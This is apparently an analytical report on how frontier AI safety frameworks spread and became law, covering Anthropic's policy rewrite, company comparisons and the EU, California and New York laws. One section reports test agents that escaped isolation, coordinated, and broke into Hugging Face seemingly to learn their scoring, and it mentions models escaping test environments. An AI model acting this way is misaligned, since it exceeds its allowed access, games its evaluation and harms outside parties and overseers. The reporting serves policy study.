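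Anthropic claims some of the credit for the other frameworks, which is in its interest, but Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, also write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) credits only the "broader conversation" on such frameworks. The most likely explanation combines all three causes: METR and Anthropic supplied the design, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made it look normal for a leading developer, and governments persuaded most of the others to adopt it.

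### Similar headings, uneven promises

METR compared all twelve frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and looked for nine elements. The number of frameworks containing each was:

- 12 for safeguards on released models
- 12 for some form of accountability
- 12 for plans to update the framework
- 11 for protecting model weights
- 9 for capability thresholds
- 9 for a schedule of tests
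- 9 for conditions under which the company would halt a release
- 8 for conditions under which it would halt development
- 7 for tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities

Every company adopted the general promises, but only some adopted thresholds and conditions for stopping, which could burden a company far more. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian developer, has neither thresholds nor conditions for stopping, so it contains no full if-then commitment.

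Frontier developers' policies also focus on different dangers than the earlier campaigns did. They most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. In METR's summary, only Cohere and NVIDIA list unlawful discrimination, which was a central concern behind both model cards and algorithmic impact assessments.

METR recorded whether each framework contained an element, but not how much the company had promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. A company scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard.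 Saying that it "may" do something earned a lower score than saying that it "will".

| Company | Elements in METR's comparison, out of 9 | Overall score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
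| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The median score was 18%. Microsoft's framework has all nine of METR's elements but scored only 18%, so a company can copy every element and still commit itself to little. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept in terms outsiders could verify. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed.

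The scores are low partly because the standard is high, since nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company could score by borrowing from its peers, combining the best score any company had received on each criterion. A company that adopted every leading practice would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Anthropic has a named officer responsible for carrying out its policy, but eight companies mention nobody in such a role. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promises a yearly outside audit. OpenAI has a board committee that oversees safety decisions, and the board can reverse them. Other companies could copy these arrangements easily, because banks and airlines have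 used similar ones for years. In risk analysis, the combined best practices would score only 39%, which suggests some of the methods don't exist yet.

This is evidence against a strong version of the imitation story, because companies copied the outline of one another's frameworks but mostly left out the provisions that would let someone challenge their decisions. But the scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies had written, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. And a company far from building a dangerous model can make ambitious promises at little risk, because it is unlikely to have to keep them soon.

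### The exception for competitors

Companies also came to include similar exceptions in their commitments. METR had suggested one in its original proposal, in case careful developers slowed down while careless ones rushed ahead. A careful developer could then continue, but it would have to say publicly that its work was no longer safe and keep pressing governments to restrict all developers.

Anthropic's first policy allowed it to lower its safeguards only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote stated that catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose such a risk. The second version, in October 2024, broadened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then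 have to acknowledge the overall danger and lobby the US government to act.

Other developers followed with similar provisions. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave the company the option of adjusting its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported. In September 2025, Google DeepMind allowed itself to consider how much its model would add to the risk from competitors' models. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible, so Meta's model could stay below the threshold if a rival's model were equally dangerous.

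A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a company that stops alone may reduce the total risk very little. But the clauses also make each company's standard depend on the others'. If one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, a second can cite that release to justify relaxing its own, and the first can then cite the second.

Some companies weakened other promises in 2025. The February draft of xAI's framework committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards, but the August version said only that xAI "may" give outside testers or government agencies fuller versions of its publications. The August version also dropped specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind stopped naming the internal councils that would review decisions and referred instead to the "appropriate governance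 function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear explanation for these changes, so it is hard to tell whether the companies had learned something or wanted more freedom.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic explained its reasons when it rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that commitment.

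Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped the original policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which competitors would have reason to strengthen their safeguards too, until the practice became an industry standard or a basis for law. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It hoped that by the time models needed safeguards no company could provide alone, governments would be helping to coordinate them.

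Anthropic thought the first two hopes had largely come true. To meet its Level 3 standard, it had built classifiers, programs that detect and block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the Level 3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks, some companies had built similar classifiers, and governments had begun to require frameworks by law.

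Anthropic had persuaded fewer people with the thresholds than it hoped, partly because it often could not tell whether a model had reached one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, the US government had turned its attention to economic growth and competition.

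Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite was that safety at the frontier is a collective-action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. If one of three developers with equally dangerous models stops work for a year to improve its security, the public still faces the danger from the other two. The cautious company also falls behind, so it can do less research on the most advanced models and has less influence over how the industry develops. Anthropic added that one company might be unable to provide some future safeguards alone. RAND has described the highest of its security levels for AI models, which would protect a model from the most capable government hackers, as "currently not possible".

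Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its Level 3 protections. Security that could stop most governments from stealing a model's weights, which the old policy would have required at higher levels, is now a recommendation for the industry. The new version also introduced two kinds of document:

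- A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, such as research projects on unprecedented levels of security. Anthropic grades its own progress, and the goals are not binding.
- A Risk Report, published every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

If Anthropic goes ahead largely because its own models add little to an already high level of risk, the report must be approved by both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

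Anthropic rewrote the policy as it was getting close to one of the thresholds. Under the old version, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Version 3.0 then replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a doubling of the speed of AI progress.

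### GovAI's criticism and partial approval

Williams and Freund at first took a rather negative view of the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. Their greatest concern was that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Breaking that promise would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and might have led regulators to intervene. A pause would have signaled convincingly that the danger was serious, and might have pushed others to act. A report calling the risk unacceptable would not have the same effect if Anthropic released the model anyway.

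This is the best reply to the collective-action argument, because it implies that a pause by one company could change what the others do. But it depends on Anthropic being willing to pause, which Williams and Freund already doubted. The exception for competitors had also made the promise conditional since 2024. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them, so they now have less reason to trust its new commitments.

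Williams and Freund also warned that competitors might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding Risk Reports or roadmaps. They argued that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, and that it should be campaigning harder for regulation if the real problem is that companies can't act safely alone. They also objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

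In the policy's favour, they argued that Anthropic had three realistic choices. It could keep the promise and pause, which it believed would leave it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could keep the promise and rely on the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third because they thought a company should not retain a commitment it will not follow. They also valued the new reports, especially those on internal models, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

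They are probably right that an honest policy is better than an empty promise, but the change still makes Anthropic harder to hold to account. Under the old policy, outsiders could compare its conduct with a standard it had set in advance, although they relied on Anthropic for the test results. A Risk Report gives them a much fuller explanation but fewer fixed rules for judging the company. In Bovens's terms, Anthropic now explains more but has given up the main consequence it had set for itself.

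### Policies since February 2026

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought that appropriate. That month it also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The July version, 3.4, requires Anthropic to disclose each place where it has removed information from a public report. But it also narrowed internal access to fully unredacted reports, which now go to at least 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance.

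The policy requires an outside review only if the Trust requests one, or if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information important for judging the risk. That threshold has been hard to define. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a year, for a ninefold gain, then doubling the rate of progress would mean making two years' gains in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the July definition, a model would not cross this part of the threshold if AI tools made research much faster but other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall pace the same.

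Anthropic also retains some conditional promises, but the conditions now concern its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a model above that threshold, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is under control. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own protections are worse. If one competitor finds a better safeguard of similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay. Each promise depends on knowing what other companies are doing, and Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information.

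By the autumn, other developers had not clearly followed Anthropic in loosening their policies, as some had feared they would. Google DeepMind strengthened its framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, judged the new version an overall improvement because it required better protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but found the new governance section thin. Anthropic's rewrite cannot have caused the earlier weakening at xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all happened in 2025.

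The evidence on other companies is less direct. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies' general safety practices, not only their frameworks. Between its previous edition and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Anthropic kept the highest overall grade, and Mistral, which had signed the Seoul pledge, came last.

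OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing severe risks, and in May 2026 it added a separate document explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). That August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the framework's highest level for cyberattacks, "Critical". The framework requires safeguards at that level even during development. OpenAI published this conclusion the day after reaching it, about four weeks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, which gave outsiders some time to ask what those safeguards were.

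## From company pledges to law: how frontier commitments became legal duties

When OpenAI made its announcement about Astra in August 2026, California could already fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. Three years earlier, no American law required a developer to have one. The legal duty grew out of promises companies made to governments and frameworks a few of them wrote voluntarily. The practice therefore moved from companies to legislatures, the opposite direction from impact assessments.

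### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models by trying to make them misbehave, and let outsiders do the same
- share information about risks with governments and each other
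- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it left out GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. But the White House set no penalties and had no way to check what the companies did.

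In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their two co-authors.

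The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Anthropic 80%, while Apple, which had signed only a few months earlier, scored 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero in that area, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft satisfied only two of the three indicators.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But Wang and colleagues point out that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making their weights easier to steal.

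Some high scores are no more informative. The companies averaged 92% on identifying AI-generated content, partly because half of them did not make audio or image models and so passed by default. The promise to protect children was so vague that Meta earned the point by working with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The study also cannot show that the pledge changed anything. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they had commercial reasons to do so anyway.

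### From Seoul to Brussels

The promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Each company agreed to publish a framework, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies chose their own thresholds, and the only penalty for missing the publication deadline was damage to their reputation.

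Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management was still voluntary but that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It gives little detail on how to meet these requirements. That detail is in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies and campaigners.

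Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it apply either way. Following the code is an accepted way for a developer to show that it complies, while a developer that refuses must persuade the European Commission by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter reads much like a company framework. The developer defines levels of risk by what a model can do, plans safeguards for each level, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Developers had been writing such documents since 2023, so the timing is consistent with regulators copying companies. Under the EU's version, however, a signatory must send its framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, which can ask questions and, since August 2026, propose fines. The public may see only a summary.

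### California's second attempt

California's first attempt at a law was SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, submit to yearly outside audits and be able to shut them down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they published in June 2025, recommended that the state "trust but verify" by letting companies design their own safety practices but making them disclose enough for others to check.

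Within weeks Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the vetoed bill, rewrote another bill, SB 53, along those lines. His office stated in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the bill would codify voluntary commitments, and linked to the Seoul text. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored it, according to the California Legislature. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls the vetoed bill, SB 1047, the stricter of the two. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the new law.

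The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who trains one has to publish a short transparency report when releasing it. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue also have to:

- publish a safety framework and follow it
- summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in each transparency report
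- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

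In its findings, the legislature described frameworks as an "industry best practice" that major developers had already established voluntarily, and complained that not all of them reported consistently. The law requires frameworks to discuss five of the nine elements that METR looked for in company frameworks: thresholds, safeguards, protection of weights, accountability and plans for updates. It leaves out a testing schedule, tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities, and conditions for halting a release or development. Each of these was also missing from at least a quarter of the company frameworks, so the law mostly required what the industry already found easy to accept.

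The law also allows developers to meet the transparency report requirement by including the information in a model card or system card. It requires them to disclose intended uses, languages and restrictions, but not how well the model works for different groups of people, which was the main point of the original model card proposal.

SB 53 also prevents California's cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks. San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition before the state acted, but it could not now pass its own law on how these developers manage such risks.

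### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 influenced each other. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, a month before Wiener rewrote SB 53. The rewritten bill was similar in scope to both the RAISE Act and SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. They did so in early 2026, and their changes removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

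| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Presumed to be covered above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Any developer of such a model | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Main documents | Framework and model reports, sent to the AI Office | Public framework and transparency reports; summaries of internal risks, sent to the state | Public framework and transparency reports |
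| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is good evidence of copying because nothing in the science requires that number. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that made developers report to the federal government, and SB 1047 used it the next year. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025, but the threshold remained in state law.

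Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which requires safety frameworks and incident reports and, unlike the other two laws, also requires independent third-party audits. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes an unusual clause in all three laws that lets a state agency recognise a federal rule at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, but breaking that rule also breaks state law. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for frameworks and audits. The three legislatures are unlikely to have invented such a specific procedure independently.

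The clause also helps defend the state laws. According to Morrison Foerster, making room for federal rules in advance reduces the chance that a court will find that a future federal law overrides the states' own. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), also credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois.

### What the law adds to a promise

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the requirements of SB 53. It said its existing Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what it thought developers should do, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

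This separation matters because California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its legal framework. If Anthropic honestly changed its mind and broke a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy, the state could not fine it for that. The state might have a case if Anthropic had misled people, since SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

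Anthropic's promise to pause shows how little the law does to stop a developer from dropping its own commitments. If that promise had been in the company's compliance framework when Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, SB 53 would have required the company to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published its reasons anyway, and the law would not have required state approval for the change.

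The law also gives developers a reason to promise less. A cautious lawyer will prefer a general description of the company's "approach", which is hard to violate, to a precise threshold that the attorney general can enforce. SB 53 therefore invites the problem that Lauren Edelman found in employment law, because it lets developers write the standard that the state will enforce.

Still, some of the lapses of 2025 would now be harder to defend. xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear explanation, which SB 53 now requires for any material change. The law also requires a transparency report by the day a frontier model is released, so publishing a model card late, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, could be a violation. The law exempts models given to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation, but it would be hard to describe a product open to the public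 that way.

The penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the penalty clause covers, and a far smaller share for Google. The EU's 3% limit would be 15 times as much for the same small company. Smaller frontier developers have some duties under SB 53, but the section on fines does not mention those developers.

California has created what Bovens calls a forum, but it is a rather private one. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the publishing and reporting rules. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will get an anonymised summary once a year, starting in January 2027. A Portland resident who finds a face scanner in a shop has a stronger position than a Californian worried about a frontier model. Developers' employees are also better placed than other Californians, because they can go to court if a developer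 retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger.

### Does the compute threshold still work?

Legislators chose a compute threshold because a developer can usually tell in advance whether a training run will cross it. They assumed that it would also identify the most capable models. Anthropic's chief science officer put that assumption in doubt on 4 December 2026, when he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026). Better algorithms had contributed more than additional computing power to recent progress.

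SB 53 counts operations from later stages of training as well as the original run. If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and 3 × 10²⁵ to refine it, the total of 9 × 10²⁵ is just under the limit, and another 2 × 10²⁵ of refinement would take it over. This does not appear to change the result for Claude. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the company's figure already includes those later stages.

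Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, because training one model above the threshold is enough. Someone replying to backslashN guesses that the largest models, sold as Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. But most of the law's duties apply to particular models. For a Claude model below the threshold, Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report, apply its legal framework or report a critical incident. The law only encourages reports about such models. Anthropic publishes system cards for them anyway, so the public relies on a voluntary practice for most of the models that SB 53 might seem to cover.

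The whistleblower rules are wider, protecting safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, large or small.

The problem mostly affects California's and New York's laws. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is at nine times the EU's threshold but below theirs. California could adopt the EU's lower figure, but better algorithms would eventually let capable models fall below that too, and a lower threshold would also cover weaker models that happened to use a lot of computing power.

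OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using a different measurement, pretraining loss, to decide when developers should slow down. Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. It does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, and a legislature would have trouble checking it from outside.

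A simpler fix would be to apply the duties to every leading model from a company that already qualifies as a large frontier developer. California could consider this when its technology department reviews the definitions, which SB 53 requires by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Kaplan's statement also casts doubt on whether they can, since public estimates of Claude's training compute had generally been too high.

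### The break-in and California's next step

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test would be scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

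It also exposed a gap in SB 53. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage counts as a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and did so in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could dispute nearly every part of that definition. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state alleged the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

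California had already passed two laws on auditing. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains how limited they are:

- SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations to verify AI systems. A developer that uses one can mention the result if someone later sues it, though the result does not settle the case. The state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for approving these organisations.
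- AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence, from 2029.

Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. A company could choose an approved auditor for the legal benefit or do without one.

On 18 September Newsom ordered agencies to put the audit laws into effect faster and to study mandatory audits and emergency shutdowns. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributed the order to alarm over rogue AI incidents and noted that it revived parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The incidents increased support for the bill's ideas, roughly as the protests of 2020 had for limits on face recognition.

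Two months later the state published its recommendations. In Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office cited dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. The largest change it proposed was that the state should set minimum safety standards, a job SB 53 leaves to each company. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists others:

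- mandatory testing by licensed auditors, whom state officials might assign
- power for the state to order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system
- reports of critical incidents within 48 hours, and reports on more kinds of incident
- possible limits on using AI to design AI, and disclosure of how much computing power developers devote to it
- protection for contractors and former employees who report dangers

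Wiener's office had said that the July 2025 version of SB 53 protected contractors, so the last proposal would restore a protection that legislators removed. Having the state assign auditors would address a problthat auditors themselves acknowledge. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that they feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, whose permission they need to continue working. A state-assigned auditor would have less to fear from giving a bad report, provided the developer still had to give it proper access.

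These were only recommendations. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers. But new California laws normally take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. Moses also expects resistance from the federal Justice Department, which has a task force for challenging state AI laws.

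Anthropic said the report moved the discussion of independent evaluation forward. The same month, its chief executive made overlapping proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which called for legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's, limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators and described its other actions as first steps towards following the framework voluntarily. Its safety framework also began as a voluntary practice before entering law through SB 53, but this time Anthropic is proposing the law at almost the same time as it adopts the practice.

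### Washington and Paris

In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Congress had not passed a general AI law by late 2026. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated explicitly that it imposed no licensing requirement.

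The next steps were less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that developers now needed permission in practice. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

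Federal officials showed more power over frontier developers than California had, since they could take a model off the market within days. But developers and the public had no published standard for judging the decision. California has published its rules but can impose only modest fines on developers that break them.

Some developers would like Congress to adopt the state rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, describes a frontier developer's blueprint that appeared the day after the June order. The blueprint proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the Californian, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. Practices that began in companies and became state law would then become national law at a company's suggestion. The plan would spare developers from following 50 sets of rules, and it would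 extend Illinois's audits to the whole country if Congress copied them faithfully. It would also prevent California from adopting most of its November recommendations, while the compute threshold in the existing laws already looks out of date.

International promises were still voluntary. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It commits them to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that it contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had both signed the Seoul pledge two and a half years earlier, which gave companies a date by which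 to publish. The Paris Call adds little for a company that already has to follow SB 53 and the European code.

### The people who carried the ideas

A fairly small group of experts worked on many of these documents. Rishi Bommasani helped score companies on the White House pledges and was a lead writer of the California report that shaped SB 53. Scott Singer, another lead writer of that report, later led *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study of how to implement SB 53. Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, had been a vice-chair in drafting the European code. Bommasani and Singer also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*.

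Others moved into the organisations that make or follow the rules. Ziosi and colleagues note that Michael Chen, another of the Carnegie writers, joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. Dean Ball, who advised on the study and had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, joined OpenAI. The four experts behind the November recommendations included Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, and Jason Goldman, who had worked for Google, Twitter and the Obama White House.

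These moves are strong evidence of contact, and they help explain why EU, California and New York laws require such similar documents. They also mean that regulators rely on people who may later work for the regulated companies, which is hard to avoid while so few people understand the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, co-led the group whose advice became SB 53 and then helped write the Carnegie study. By the time California published its recommendations for strengthening the law, he was Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and gave the company's response.

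## Do the conditions that spread earlier norms hold for frontier safety commitments?

Safety documents have spread among frontier developers, and legislators have made some compulsory. Promises that could require large sacrifices from a developer, such as delaying a release, have been less successful. Anthropic dropped the best-known such promise in February 2026. Comparing its policy with Canada's impact assessment, a government practice with similar aims, helps explain why.

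### A Canadian impact assessment beside a responsible scaling policy

In the table below, Canada's impact levels run from I (lowest) to IV. The Canadian column follows the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 directive, and the other follows Anthropic's policy as of July 2026.

| | Canadian algorithmic impact assessment | Anthropic's responsible scaling policy |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A department plans to launch software that makes or supports an official decision about someone, or changes what existing software does | Three to six months have passed since the last Risk Report |
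| Who assesses | The department, plus at least one expert reviewer from Level II upward | Anthropic, with outside reviewers only in certain cases |
| Who approves | The head of the department at Level III; the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, at Level IV | Anthropic; its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve if it goes ahead largely because its models add little to existing risk |
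| What the public sees | The completed assessment and the reviewers' findings, in full or in summary, before launch | A Risk Report that shows where Anthropic has removed information |
| What follows from a bad result | Stricter conditions, such as a human making the final decision | An explanation of why the benefits justify the risk; a promised delay only in situations that depend on competitors |
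| Who can change the rules | Central government | Anthropic |

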